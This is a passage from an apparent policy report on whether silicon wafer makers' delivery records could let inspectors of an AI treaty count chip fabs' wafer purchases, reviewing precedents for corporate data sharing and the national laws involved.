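A supplier with a fifth of the fab's business has therefore raised the upper limit to 30 percent above the declared intake, even with every other customer cooperating. At the yield assumed in the statistical example, the extra 15,000 wafers could become 450,000 large AI chips a month. The fab may well have received exactly the 50,000 wafers it declared, but inspectors couldn't rule out 65,000 from delivery records.

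The limit depends more on the silent supplier's size than on its share of the fab's orders. If the supplier were as large as Eswin and had only 3 percent of its capacity free, the limit would be 80,000 wafers. A supplier with no spare capacity would add nothing, so the method works best in a shortage. Even then, a supplier could draw on stock from earlier production or secretly send this fab wafers promised to other customers. That diversion would be discovered only if those customers reported what they received.

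Inspectors could lower the limit with information about the fab. If its machines can process only 55,000 wafers a month, it can't have made chips on 65,000 that month. But this doesn't help if the fab passes blank wafers on to an undeclared fab, because those wafers never go through the first fab's machines.

A state that wanted extra wafers would look for a supplier that doesn't report, so the gaps in the records would not be random. Its fabs could move their orders to that supplier in advance for ordinary commercial reasons. Records that cover 80 percent of a fab's purchases may therefore include none of the extra wafers.

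### After delivery

Even if every supplier reported fully, inspectors would have only a count of blank wafers. A thousand wafers can become tens of thousands of AI processors, or none if the fab makes phone chips. The fab might also scrap the wafers, use them to adjust its machines, store them or resell them. The supplier's order, shipping note and invoice would be the same in each case.

Suppliers pick up hints about a fab's products and processes. A fab that starts ordering a different specification may be changing its products, and a complaint may describe the process in which a wafer failed. But a fab that wanted to hide something could choose its complaints carefully, and chip makers have commercial reasons to tell suppliers only what they need to know.

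The fab's own production history is the main record of what became of each wafer. While the wafers are whole, their laser-written codes could link that history to the wafer maker's records, and the fab would have to explain any delivered wafer whose code never appears in its history. The link weakens at the end of production, when the chip maker usually grinds down the back of the wafer, where the code commonly is, and saws the rest into chips. An unregistered AI chip found in a secret data centre would have no mark from the wafer maker to trace.

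## When have companies given customer records to governments or inspectors?

To count a fab's wafers from outside, inspectors would need records that wafer makers normally keep secret. No channel exists for sharing these records with inspectors, but chip makers, chemical companies and wafer makers have all given sensitive data to outsiders, revealing very different amounts about their customers.

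| Case | Who asked, and with what power | What companies gave about customers | What they kept back |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip shortage questionnaire, 2021 | US Commerce Department; voluntary, with a threat of compulsion | Mostly sales by industry or by type of use | Customer names, in most filings |
| US industry survey, reported in 2023 | US Commerce Department; fine or prison for refusal | Sales by end use; fabs also named some of their suppliers | Unknown, though the law required full answers |
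| Reviews of the GlobalWafers and Siltronic merger, 2021–22 | Competition authorities; the merger needed their approval | Largest customers' shares of revenue, at least in Singapore | Little from the authorities, names and figures from the public |
| US foundry due diligence rule, 2025 | US Commerce Department; permission to export | Vetting forms and reports on chip designers | Unknown |
| Nuclear procurement outreach, from 2006 | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA); voluntary | Suspicious enquiries and refused exports | Ordinary sales |
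| Chemical Weapons Convention, from 1997 | National governments, for an international inspectorate; compulsory | Types of buyer and destination countries, with names only for certain transfers | Most customer names |
| Silicon Manufacturers Group | The wafer makers' own trade association; voluntary | Nothing, only each company's shipments | All customer data |

No leak of customer data from any of these cases is publicly known. That is only mildly reassuring, because a company may never find out that its figures have reached a rival or a foreign ministry.

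### The questionnaire of 2021

In 2021, a chip shortage was stopping production at car factories, and the US government suspected some companies of hoarding. In September, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs US export controls, asked companies around the world for data. Its *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) set a deadline of 8 November and invited answers from materials suppliers as well as chip makers.

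For the products with the largest backlog of orders, the bureau asked each company to name its top three customers, estimate the percentage of the product's sales that went to each, and give the product's sales for the past month. Multiplying each customer's percentage by the monthly sales would have given a rough monthly figure for that customer, which is close to what a treaty inspectorate would want. The question also applied to chip makers' suppliers, so a wafer maker that followed the form would have named fabs as its customers.

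The companies didn't have to answer. But according to Bloomberg's *All Major Chipmakers Pledge to Give U.S. Requested Data*, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called the heads of all the major chip producers, and on the day of the deadline she repeated that the government could make them comply under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War national-security law.

The department's promises about secrecy were inconsistent. A company could file a confidential version of its answers alongside a public one if it gave a legal reason for secrecy. But in the *Supporting Statement* it wrote to get the form approved within the US government, the Bureau of Industry and Security promised in one place to protect confidential business information and said in another that there were "no assurances of confidentiality". A foreign chip maker whose lawyer read both passages would have had good reason to leave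 out its customers' names.

The request met strong objections in Taiwan. TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, said the company "absolutely will not hand over sensitive information", especially client data, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). Taiwan's economics ministry said that chip makers would not give up trade secrets without their customers' consent. An investor petitioned a Taiwanese court to stop TSMC from giving customers' names to foreign governments. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that Kung Ming-hsin, a government minister who sat on TSMC's board, told legislators that confidentiality agreements bound the company.

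South Korea's trade ministry also expressed concern about the scope of the request. A source quoted by eeNews Analog said that if all the requested data leaked, a client could easily play one chip maker off against another. An analyst in the same article cited "geopolitical risks" as a reason for Samsung and SK Hynix to withhold customer data.

TSMC sent three documents to the US government. Caixin's *Chipmaker TSMC Assures Customer Confidentiality in Data Submission to Washington* (2021) reports that the public document gave revenue and the shares of different chip types in production, but left out customer names, inventories and bottlenecks. TSMC said no part of its response contained customer-specific information, but outsiders can't check the other two documents, which were restricted.

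Samsung told Bloomberg that, after consulting the Commerce Department, it had disclosed nothing about customers "due to contractual obligations". It had planned this while it still faced the threat of compulsion. Three days before the deadline, Lee and Yang (2021) reported in *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data* that Samsung and SK Hynix would leave out details to protect trade secrets. The two companies grouped their sales by chip use instead of by client, according to Hankyoreh's *S. Korean chipmakers submitted data to US, but left out sensitive information* (2021).

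Most other companies did much the same. By 9 November, 67 companies had filed. About 40 had made their filings public, and most of those filings contained no customer information, according to ETNews' *Consider the scope of submissions from overseas companies such as TSMC*. By then the Commerce Department had backed down and said it would accept figures for each industry instead of customer details. ETNews also reports that the Korean companies filed their key information privately but still left out their trade secrets, so they did not name customers even when they could do so privately.

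The Taiwanese chip maker Powerchip may have been an exception. Taiwan News, citing a television report, said the company filled in every space on the form. If so, Powerchip may have named its customers voluntarily, although its answers could still have been vague.

Caixin lists GlobalWafers, a large wafer maker, among the first 23 companies to file, which shows that it was willing to respond to a foreign government's voluntary questionnaire. Caixin doesn't describe the company's answers. It is not known whether GlobalWafers told that government which fabs buy its wafers, but it probably didn't, given what its customers were doing at the time.

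The South China Morning Post's *Chinese critics express dismay over Taiwan chip maker TSMC’s compliance* describes criticism in China of TSMC for complying with a US request for chip supply chain information, even though the company had already promised to withhold confidential customer information. A Taiwanese ministry said it was not appropriate for it to know what the companies had submitted, according to the Taipei Times' *TSMC answers US chip supply chain request*.

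The U.S. Department of Commerce eventually received more than 150 responses to its request for information about the semiconductor supply chain, compared with the 100 it had expected. In *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022), the department praised the quality of the responses and published only medians and other summary findings. For example, the median buyer's stock of hard-to-get chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days in 2021. The department also said it was following up with companies that had given too little detail or had not responded.

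Sales figures grouped by industry are good enough for finding out which kinds of chip are scarce, but treaty inspectors would need sales figures for each fab. If Shin-Etsu reported its wafer sales to "logic chip makers" as a group, inspectors couldn't tell whether any one fab had bought more than it declared.

### The same agency with stronger powers

The Bureau of Industry and Security soon ran another survey of the chip industry, which Congress had ordered, and this time companies had to answer. The bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites Section 705 of the Defense Production Act as the source of its power to compel answers. Raimondo had threatened to use the same law in 2021.

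The survey form, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment*, sets a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The bureau would return incomplete surveys to the company. Section 705 prohibits the government from publishing a company's answers unless the president determines that withholding them would harm national defence. The bureau also promised to share only aggregated data outside government.

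Part of the form covers chip makers' wafer supply. Chip makers had to state how many wafers each facility could start processing in a week and how many weeks' supply of wafers they kept in stock. If they had trouble obtaining a particular wafer, they also had to name its primary and secondary suppliers and give the percentage that each provided. The questions also applied to facilities outside the United States.

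Those answers would be quite useful to an inspector. A fab that starts 10,000 wafers a week and keeps six weeks' supply has roughly 60,000 blank wafers in stock, and the inspector could tell from the suppliers' names whose delivery records to request. The form also asks for sales revenue by end use, such as cars or mobile devices, which reveals no more than what Samsung gave voluntarily.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Assessment of the Status of the Microelectronics Industrial Base* (2023) presented the results, again as totals and percentages. One result was that companies were worried about finding US sources of bare wafers, gases and wet chemicals.

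A $10,000 fine is trivial for a large chip maker. The prison term matters more to the executive who signs the form, but the main effect of compulsion may have been to give companies a legal reason to disclose customer information. Confidentiality agreements usually allow disclosures that the law requires. Samsung cited its contracts when it withheld customer information in 2021, and a legal order would probably have removed that obstacle. A voluntary request is hardest on a cooperative company, which has to break its word to its customers in order to help.

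The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 went further and made chip makers report on their customers. It followed the discovery that chips made by TSMC had reached Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, which a former TSMC lawyer co-wrote, explains how Chinese firms could use shell companies and intermediary design firms to hide their identity when ordering from a foundry.

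The rule covers processors and other logic chips made with 16/14-nanometre or more advanced technology. To export such a chip without a licence, a fab needs an attestation of the chip's performance from a designer or packaging company that the US government accepts, or from the fab itself if it does the packaging. The fab must also complete a vetting form for all its chip design customers and report periodically to the bureau. Designers based in Taiwan or a close US ally can qualify unless their headquarters are in China.

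A company that withholds information can lose the sale, because the government may refuse the export if a fab can't get a reliable attestation, even when the chip is too weak to be restricted. CSIS cites reports that fabs such as TSMC have stopped shipping some orders packaged at Chinese facilities. The United States can impose such terms on a Taiwanese company because it claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology. CSIS expects this leverage to shrink if the American technological lead does.

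In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a companion measure that limited exports of AI chips to most countries, but it left the foundry rule in place. Under the foundry rule's original timetable, fabs had to file periodic reports only until 13 April 2026. After that date, designers had to apply to the bureau for approval themselves. Unless the department extended the reporting period, the rule is a precedent for requiring fabs to report on their customers temporarily and then requiring the customers to identify themselves.

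CSIS also doubts that the bureau has the capacity to enforce the two rules, which rely heavily on what companies report about themselves. Exporters generally can't see whether a customer passes its chips on to someone else. Wafer makers' reports would have the same weakness, so an inspectorate would need staff to check them as well as the power to demand them.

### Data in exchange for approval

Merger reviews are the only known case of a government receiving data about wafer makers' customers. GlobalWafers needed several competition authorities to approve its purchase of Siltronic for about €4 billion, and none of them could assess the wafer market without private sales figures.

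The Singaporean decision discussed earlier best shows what information the companies provided. In it, CCCS discusses how much of each company's worldwide revenue came from each of its five largest customers. CCCS deleted the percentages and the customers' names from the published text, and gave market shares only as broad ranges, such as 20 to 40 percent for the merged company.

GlobalWafers answered two CCCS requests for further information within a week, replying on 8 March 2021 to a request made on 1 March, and on 15 March to one made on 10 March. Fewer than half of the other companies that CCCS contacted replied at all. GlobalWafers wanted something from the authority, while most of the others had little to gain from answering.

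China's market regulator also reviewed the merger. Ashurst reports that the regulator estimated the merged company would have 30 to 35 percent of the Chinese market for 200 mm float-zone wafers, so it must have had sales figures or estimates for China. Any information it received about individual customers isn't public. It probably had a list of the largest ones, because merger authorities commonly ask for their names and contact details so that officials can question them.

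The regulator's conditions would have required the merged company to treat Chinese customers no worse than others on price, quantity and delivery date. To check this, officials would have needed to compare the company's dealings with Chinese and foreign fabs. They never did so, because the merger lapsed within weeks.

China's Anti-Monopoly Law requires officials to keep business secrets they learn in their work confidential, and the German, Japanese and Singaporean authorities have similar duties. Authorities that discuss a merger with each other, as some did in this case, normally need a company's permission to share its confidential data abroad. Merging companies often give permission because they want consistent decisions without delay.

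So a Taiwanese wafer maker filed commercial information with the government in Beijing when enough money depended on it. That is encouraging for a treaty that China would have to trust. But the data CCCS discusses were company-wide revenue percentages, supplied for one decision. They wouldn't show how many wafers a particular fab received in a particular month, which a merger authority wouldn't need to know.

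### What nuclear inspectors learn from suppliers

The IAEA began asking suppliers for information after Libya's secret nuclear weapons programme came to light in December 2003, along with the international network that had supplied it. The agency had noticed only weak signs of the programme beforehand and hadn't known whether they mattered. In November 2004, it set up a unit to study covert nuclear trade.

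In 2006 the agency launched an outreach programme to collect trade information from governments and companies, according to *Unfair Trade* (Tarvainen, 2009), an article by the unit's head in the agency's own magazine. The agency's General Conference, the yearly meeting of all member states, had asked for this kind of cooperation, and the agency approached governments one at a time. By the end of 2007 it had contacted about 20, and by the time of the article several were passing on information about refused exports and about enquiries that companies had received but not fulfilled. The agency's staff also proposed that its governing board ask all member states to volunteer such information, including relevant information from commercial suppliers, but the committee that considered the proposal couldn't agree on a recommendation.

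The idea behind the programme is that a secret nuclear effort has to buy some sensitive items on the open market. A pump maker may overlook one odd request from an unknown trading company, but an analyst who sees similar requests to three manufacturers in different countries may recognise a pattern. According to the IAEA's description of a trade analyst's working day, the analyst compares quantities, dates, and the names and addresses of suppliers and recipients. If something doesn't fit, the agency follows up with the state concerned.

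The agency and each participating government agree on how to keep the information confidential. The agency's overall record on secrecy is mixed, since its confidential reports on Iran regularly reach journalists soon after member states receive them. Those reports contain inspection findings rather than companies' tips, but a wafer maker might still worry that its information would leak.

Companies lose little by taking part, because an unfulfilled enquiry involves no customer to offend and usually no contract to break. They also have a selfish reason to be careful, since a company that violates export controls can face penalties of up to $100 million and lose the right to export, as Tarvainen notes. Although the programme is voluntary, it draws on a habit of screening customers that the law has encouraged.

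A similar programme for wafers could help in the case described earlier, where an undeclared fab tries to open its own account with a foreign wafer maker. The sales office could refuse the unknown buyer and pass on its name. The programme wouldn't help with extra wafers sold to a familiar customer.

### What chemical companies have to declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest existing model for compulsory reports from private industry to an international inspectorate. It has been in force since 1997 and has 193 member states, including the United States, China, Japan, Germany and South Korea. Taiwan, the home of GlobalWafers, is not a member. Each member state must pass laws that bind companies to the treaty's duties. A company sends its declaration to a national authority, which forwards the required information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

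How much the OPCW learns depends on how dangerous the chemical is. The treaty lists the most sensitive ones in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with very few peaceful uses. Both governments normally have to notify the OPCW at least 30 days before any of these moves from one member state to another, and they later declare the quantity, recipient and purpose.

Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses. A plant that handles more than a threshold amount declares exact yearly quantities, but it doesn't have to name its buyers. It declares whether domestic sales went to other industry, to traders or elsewhere, and which countries it exported to directly.

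Most plants covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention make ordinary organic chemicals that appear on none of its schedules. A site that synthesises more than 200 tonnes of these chemicals a year falls under the rules, but its production is declared only within wide ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. The declarations give the OPCW no information about the site's customers. Inspectors visit a sample of these sites, and before the pandemic they made about 240 industrial inspections a year across all categories. During a visit, they may examine records relevant to their task, so they can see information that the declarations leave out.

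A blank silicon wafer is much more like an ordinary organic chemical than a nerve agent, because nearly every buyer has a legitimate use for it. If an AI treaty followed the chemical weapons treaty, wafer makers might have to report only rough totals, which would be useless for checking a single fab. Negotiators would have to argue that wafers sold to advanced fabs deserve the detailed treatment that the chemical weapons treaty reserves for its most dangerous substances.

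Another part of the Chemical Weapons Convention, its rule on exports to non-members, would be easier to copy. When a member state exports Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large amounts, to a non-member, it must require a certificate from that country stating the quantities, the end uses, and the names and addresses of the end users. An AI treaty could require the same for wafers sent to non-members, where inspectors would have no right to visit the fab.

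Two chemical companies with ties to wafer manufacturing almost certainly have sites that must be declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention and are open to inspection. Shin-Etsu Chemical makes vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC, and Wacker, Siltronic's former parent, makes vinyl acetate and the ingredients of silicones. Both produce organic chemicals in quantities far above the convention's 200-tonne threshold, though governments don't normally publish which sites inspectors have visited. The companies therefore have experience with the paperwork in their chemical businesses, but the declarations would contain nothing about wafer customers because the convention doesn't cover silicon wafers.

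Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex, states can classify what they submit, OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and a commission handles disputes over breaches. But the annex also gives member states routine access to one another's declarations, so the rules protect companies from publicity and careless officials more than from foreign governments. This is probably one reason states agreed to declare so little about customers.

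The OPCW has had security problems. In 2018, the Dutch government expelled four Russian intelligence officers who had tried to break into the OPCW's computer network. In 2019, internal documents about its investigation of an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, leaked. Neither incident is known to have exposed a company's declaration, but an AI inspectorate would face similar threats. A list of every advanced fab's wafer purchases would be a more tempting target than most chemical declarations.

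### The wafer makers' own totals

Wafer makers in the Silicon Manufacturers Group, a committee within the industry association SEMI, already give SEMI their shipment data, which it adds up and publishes every quarter. No government requires this. The companies take part because they want reliable figures for the size of their market, and each can get them only if its rivals contribute too.

SEMI's *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments Reach Record High in Third Quarter of 2021* (2021) gives shipments of 3,649 million square inches for that quarter. SEMI's *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments and Revenue Set New Records in 2021* (2022) gives shipments of 14,165 million square inches and revenue of more than $12 billion for the full year. Dividing the year's revenue by the area shipped gives about 85 cents a square inch, or a little over $90 for the area of a 300 mm wafer.

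That is about all an outsider can learn. A member can learn slightly more, because it can subtract its own shipments from the total to see what all the others sold together. Neither can find out how much any other company shipped or who bought it.

Still, the group shows that competing wafer makers can agree on what counts as a shipment and report it regularly to a body they all trust. An inspectorate collecting customer figures would need similar common definitions, particularly because consignment stock can make the same delivery appear in different months. It would find it harder to gain the wafer makers' trust, because SEMI works for them and their industry, while an inspectorate would be investigating their best customers.

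### Why some companies named customers and others refused

TSMC's dealings with the Bureau of Industry and Security come closest to a controlled comparison. In 2021 the bureau asked for customers' names and TSMC refused. Under the 2025 rule, TSMC had to vet its customers and report on them to keep exporting their chips freely. The company and the agency were the same in both cases, and the main difference was the consequence of refusing.

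The incentives had also changed by 2025. TSMC had been embarrassed by the chips that reached Huawei and had its own reasons to examine its customers more carefully. Designers had a reason to cooperate too, since one that wouldn't identify itself might not get its chips, whereas in 2021 TSMC's customers had gained nothing from being named. A treaty could create a similar incentive by accepting a fab's chips as legal only if the fab consents to wafer reports.

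Whether a company needs something from the authority seems to matter more than the size of the fine. GlobalWafers wanted a merger and fabs want to export, and both have far more at stake than $10,000. The threat in 2021 was vaguer. Companies could guess that the US government wouldn't prosecute chipmakers during a shortage, and the Commerce Department relaxed its request before the deadline.

Confidentiality seems necessary but not sufficient for obtaining detailed data. Every authority that obtained such data offered some protection, but Samsung and SK Hynix could respond privately in 2021 and still left out their customers. Aggregation makes companies more willing to take part, as the Silicon Manufacturers Group shows, but only if the recipient never sees the individual figures. In the merger reviews and the compulsory US survey, by contrast, officials saw each company's answers and aggregated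 or deleted them only for publication.

These seven cases differ in too many ways to show how much each factor matters. But they suggest that a purely voluntary appeal to wafer makers might produce total shipment figures and tips about strange buyers. With the possible exception of Powerchip, the companies that gave officials details about their regular customers did so because the law required it or because they needed the authority's approval.

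## Would wafer makers in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea share customer volumes?

None of the five large wafer makers has a commercial reason to volunteer its customers' volumes, so a treaty would need their governments to pass laws requiring it. A national authority would then forward the figures to the inspectorate, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Taiwan, which can join very few treaties, would need a special arrangement. Whether the volumes are shared would therefore depend on what the four governments would agree to, and on how hard the companies and their customers would lobby against it.

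### Contracts and customers

Supply contracts usually treat quantities, prices and forecasts as confidential unless the law requires disclosure, and even then the supplier often has to warn the customer first. A national reporting law would allow disclosure under these contracts, but a letter from an international inspectorate would not, because the inspectorate has no legal power over the company.

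The warning gives the customer time to object, and large chip makers would have good reason to. Suppose a fab can process 50,000 wafers a month and its suppliers' reports show that it received 35,000. Anyone who saw the reports would conclude that about 30 percent of the fab's capacity was idle. A chip designer could use that to demand a lower price, and a rival could use it to time a price cut. TSMC, Samsung and Intel compete to make chips for other firms, and all three are among Siltronic's largest customers, so one leak from Siltronic could reveal each company's wafer volumes to the other two.

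Customers could also punish a supplier that reported their volumes by moving orders to other wafer makers. Siltronic would find this hard to bear, because it lost €77.9 million in 2025 on sales of about €1.35 billion and ended the year with net debt of €836.5 million. Losing orders worth 5 percent of its sales would reduce its revenue by about €67 million.

A fab can credibly threaten to leave a wafer maker that reports its customers' volumes, because it can move orders among its qualified suppliers without new tests. But the threat works only if at least one of those suppliers doesn't report. If all of them had to report, a customer that left Siltronic for SUMCO would gain no secrecy. Wafer makers would therefore probably care more about whether their competitors had to report too than about the size of any fine. Chinese wafer makers could undermine this arrangement, since a fab that had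 qualified Eswin could move its orders there unless China made Eswin report as well.

### How China could punish a supplier

Since 2020, China has adopted several rules against foreign sanctions and similar measures. *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026), a guide by the American law firm Debevoise, lists most of them. The table shows the main ones, with an inference about whether a wafer maker's report could trigger each.

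| Rule | What it targets | Could a report on wafer volumes trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List, 2020 | Foreign companies that break off normal business with Chinese firms or discriminate against them | Only if the supplier also stopped selling, or reported on Chinese customers alone |
| Blocking Rules, January 2021 | Foreign laws that stop Chinese parties from trading with third countries | Unlikely, because a report doesn't stop any trade |
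| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, June 2021, with detailed rules from March 2025 | People and companies that help to impose discriminatory measures on China | Possibly, if another government used the reports for sanctions |
| Data Security Law, 2021 | Giving foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies data stored in China without approval | Yes for records kept in China, no for records kept in Tokyo or Munich |
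| Decree 834, April 2026 | Unlawful collection of supply-chain information in China, and discrimination that harms China's supply chains | Possibly, depending on where and how the supplier got its figures |
| Decree 835, April 2026 | Anyone who helps to carry out a foreign state's measure that China has declared unlawful | Yes, once China had made such a declaration |

Under Article 15 of Decree 834, China can investigate a foreign company that interrupts normal transactions or discriminates against Chinese parties, if this substantially harms or threatens the country's supply chains. A wafer maker would have a good defence if it kept delivering and reported its customers in every country, but not if it reported only its Chinese customers. The penalties include bans on trading with China or investing there, and can extend to companies that the offender controls.

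Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* summarises Article 13 of the decree as a ban on unauthorised investigations of supply chains in China. The Chinese law firm's own translation of the article is narrower and applies to people who collect supply chain information in breach of other Chinese laws. Debevoise thinks the article is unlikely to cover information requests that form part of an ordinary transaction. A supplier's record of its own sales should therefore be safe, but counting its consignment stock inside a Chinese fab and sending the count to foreign inspectors would be riskier.

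Article 14 of Decree 834 applies to international organisations as well as foreign states, so China could in principle take countermeasures against the inspectorate and anyone China held responsible for helping it.

Decree 835 is the bigger danger, because China has already used it against requests for information. In May 2026 the Justice Ministry declared the European Union's cross-border investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, unlawful and barred anyone from helping to carry it out. The EU was investigating whether Nuctech had benefited from foreign subsidies. In the disputed request, the European Commission asked Nuctech's companies in the EU for access to employees' emails, according to the legal website Conflict of Laws. The ministry made a similar declaration in August about an EU investigation of the retailer JD.com.

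*State Council Decree 835*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, notes that the ministry's August declaration objected to demands for information about business in China that the ministry considered excessive, but didn't challenge the EU's right to review JD.com's case. The ministry didn't specify which demands were excessive, and CMS warns that suppliers and customers could also break the rule by helping to answer them. A wafer maker could face the same problem if Japan ordered it to report what it delivers to SMIC.

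Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* reports that China cited its restrictions on giving foreign authorities data stored in China in the Nuctech case. One important difference is that a Japanese company's sales ledger is its own record and is normally kept in Japan.

If a company helps with a measure that China has declared unlawful, China can fine it, freeze its assets and ban it from dealing with Chinese firms. Its Chinese customers can also sue it in Chinese courts. Only Chinese citizens and organisations can ask for an exemption, although the law firm Debevoise thinks a foreign company's Chinese subsidiary counts as a Chinese organisation.

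China has rarely used these powers. The Commerce Ministry issued its first blocking order in May 2026, more than five years after it adopted the Blocking Rules, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China’s first prohibition order targets the EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation*. By the time of the JD.com case, CMS knew of no company on the Malicious Entity List, the new blacklist under Decree 835. But the two declarations about EU investigations came only three months apart, so the older record may understate the risk.

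China can also retaliate without citing any of these rules, as it did with its duties on Japanese dichlorosilane. It could tell fabs to buy fewer foreign wafers, but it already encourages them to do so, and suppliers have less to fear from losing sales they expect to lose anyway. A complete ban would also hurt China's most advanced fabs, which still need some foreign wafers.

Much of this risk would disappear if China joined the treaty and accepted the reporting rule. China could still call a particular request excessive, as it did with the EU, because a Japanese or German law implementing the treaty would still be a foreign state's measure. Wafer makers would therefore want the treaty to bar every member from punishing a company for a required report. If China stayed out, wafer makers would face the full risk, and their governments would have to decide whether to compensate them.

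### Japan

Japan matters most, because Shin-Etsu and SUMCO are the two largest wafer makers.

Japan's main trade-secret law, the Unfair Competition Prevention Act, protects technical or business information that is useful, not publicly known, and managed as a secret. Information about a fab's wafer purchases can meet all three conditions. However, the Act punishes people who obtain a secret improperly, or who disclose a secret entrusted to them for unfair gain or to harm its owner. A wafer maker that filed a report because another law required it would have neither aim. Company lawyers would still want clear legislation requiring the reports, because violations of the Act carry up to ten years in prison, and larger fines when a secret goes abroad.

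Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 lets ministers ask companies that make, import or sell designated goods about their production, sales, purchases and stocks. This power is in the part of the Act on strengthening supply chains for critical materials, which The Japan Times (2022) describes as one of its four pillars. The government designated semiconductors in 2022. But most companies only have to try to answer, and the Act sets no penalty if they don't. Companies that take subsidies under the Act, including SUMCO, must report regularly on the projects the state is paying for.

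Japan has stronger powers over exports. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* describes how Japan used its 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in 2023. The law also lets officials demand reports from exporters. It would not cover deliveries from a Japanese wafer plant to a Japanese fab, so Japan would need a new law to get complete reports. It has passed such laws before, for instance to make chemical companies report under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

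Neither Shin-Etsu nor SUMCO has a controlling shareholder who could veto cooperation, but they are exposed to China in different ways. SUMCO makes almost nothing but wafers, so China could hurt it mainly by cutting wafer orders. Shin-Etsu also sells PVC, silicones and chipmaking chemicals, and it makes rare-earth magnets, for which China dominates the supply of raw materials. China could therefore put pressure on Shin-Etsu without disrupting the supply of wafers to Chinese fabs. But Shin-Etsu is also large and diverse enough to survive a dispute that would badly damage a smaller company.

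Japan has no well-known public position on sharing chip makers' customer data. The closest evidence is its export controls on chipmaking equipment, which show that Japan will restrict its companies' sales when the United States wants it to and the Japanese government shares the concern. Having to report customer data would cost those companies less than losing a sale.

### Taiwan

Taiwan punishes people who leak business secrets abroad severely, and its government has good reason to worry about where the data would go.

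Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act covers information used in production, sales or operations if it is secret, valuable and reasonably well protected. People who disclose a secret without permission, intending it for use abroad or in mainland China, face one to ten years in prison. The National Security Act, amended in 2022, sets a longer maximum sentence for secrets involving "core key technologies", a list that includes advanced chipmaking. Anyone who passes one to mainland China or another foreign power faces up to twelve years.

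A count of blank wafers is business information and probably isn't a core key technology, but suppliers have recent reason to be cautious. In 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged several people over the alleged theft of TSMC's most advanced process technology. They later charged the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker that had employed one of the accused. The case showed that Taiwan will prosecute a major supplier over TSMC's information, although the technical secrets at issue were far more sensitive than delivery figures.

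A law ordering GlobalWafers to report would authorise the disclosure, but Taiwan's legislature would have to pass it knowing that the figures would go to an inspectorate in which China had a leading role. The figures might help Chinese military planners estimate TSMC's spare capacity, as well as how many blank wafers the island had in stock and therefore how long its fabs could keep working under a blockade. The legislature could reasonably refuse for that last reason alone.

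Taiwan's government can demand some data through export licensing. In early 2025, CSIS knew of no US ally that had publicly imposed American-style controls on Chinese chip and AI companies. That June, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies need permission to export controlled goods to them. Officials learn about some Chinese sales from the permits, but nothing about deliveries to TSMC at home. The government's clearest statement on foreign requests for customer data is still its objection to the 2021 American questionnaire.

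GlobalWafers' largest shareholder is Sino-American Silicon Products, another Taiwanese company. Of the five large wafer makers, GlobalWafers is the most directly exposed to Chinese law because it has a plant in Kunshan, near Shanghai. China's data rules apply to records kept there, and Chinese officials could inspect the plant or restrict its business.

Taiwan's treaty status is the other difficulty, because most countries don't recognise it as a state and Beijing opposes its membership of international bodies open only to states. Nuclear inspections provide a model for dealing with this.

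Taiwan lost China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, and the IAEA expelled it the same year. The agency has kept inspecting nuclear material on the island under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States that took effect that December. When the United States broke off formal relations with Taiwan in 1979, Congress passed a law that kept such agreements in force. The two governments now deal with each other through nominally private institutes. Taiwan also accepted the agency's stricter inspection measures in the late 1990s. The IAEA reports its findings separately, under the name "Taiwan, China", which lets Beijing tolerate the arrangement.

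This worked partly because the United States supplied Taiwan with reactors and fuel, and could have withheld them. It needed that leverage because Taiwan was secretly working towards a nuclear weapon. Inspections raised suspicions in the 1970s, but the programme ended only in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese scientist defected and the United States forced Taiwan to shut its main research reactor.

An AI treaty could use the same legal arrangement. GlobalWafers would report to a Taiwanese authority, which would pass the figures to the inspectorate under a three-way agreement with the United States. The United States would again have leverage, because Taiwan's fabs depend on American equipment and software. But the nuclear precedent is limited, because China didn't join the IAEA until 1984 and nuclear inspections never required Taiwan to disclose much about its most important industry. Taiwan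 would probably insist that Chinese staff never see its figures, and China might not accept a treaty that treated its inspectors differently.

Taiwan could also join the treaty the way it joined the World Trade Organization in 2002, as a "separate customs territory", a category that doesn't require statehood. This category suits a treaty about deliveries of goods quite well, but the members would have to write it into the treaty from the start.

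### Germany

German law presents the fewest obstacles. The Trade Secrets Act of 2019, which implements an EU directive, allows disclosures that another law requires or permits. It also protects people who reveal wrongdoing when this serves the public interest, so a Siltronic employee who reported a suspicious delivery address might have a defence even without a treaty.

German officials can demand documents from exporters to check compliance with foreign trade law. According to CSIS, the EU can't require its members to control semiconductor exports, but each member can restrict unlisted goods on public security grounds. As in Japan, these powers cover exports, so they would not provide a full list of a wafer maker's customers.

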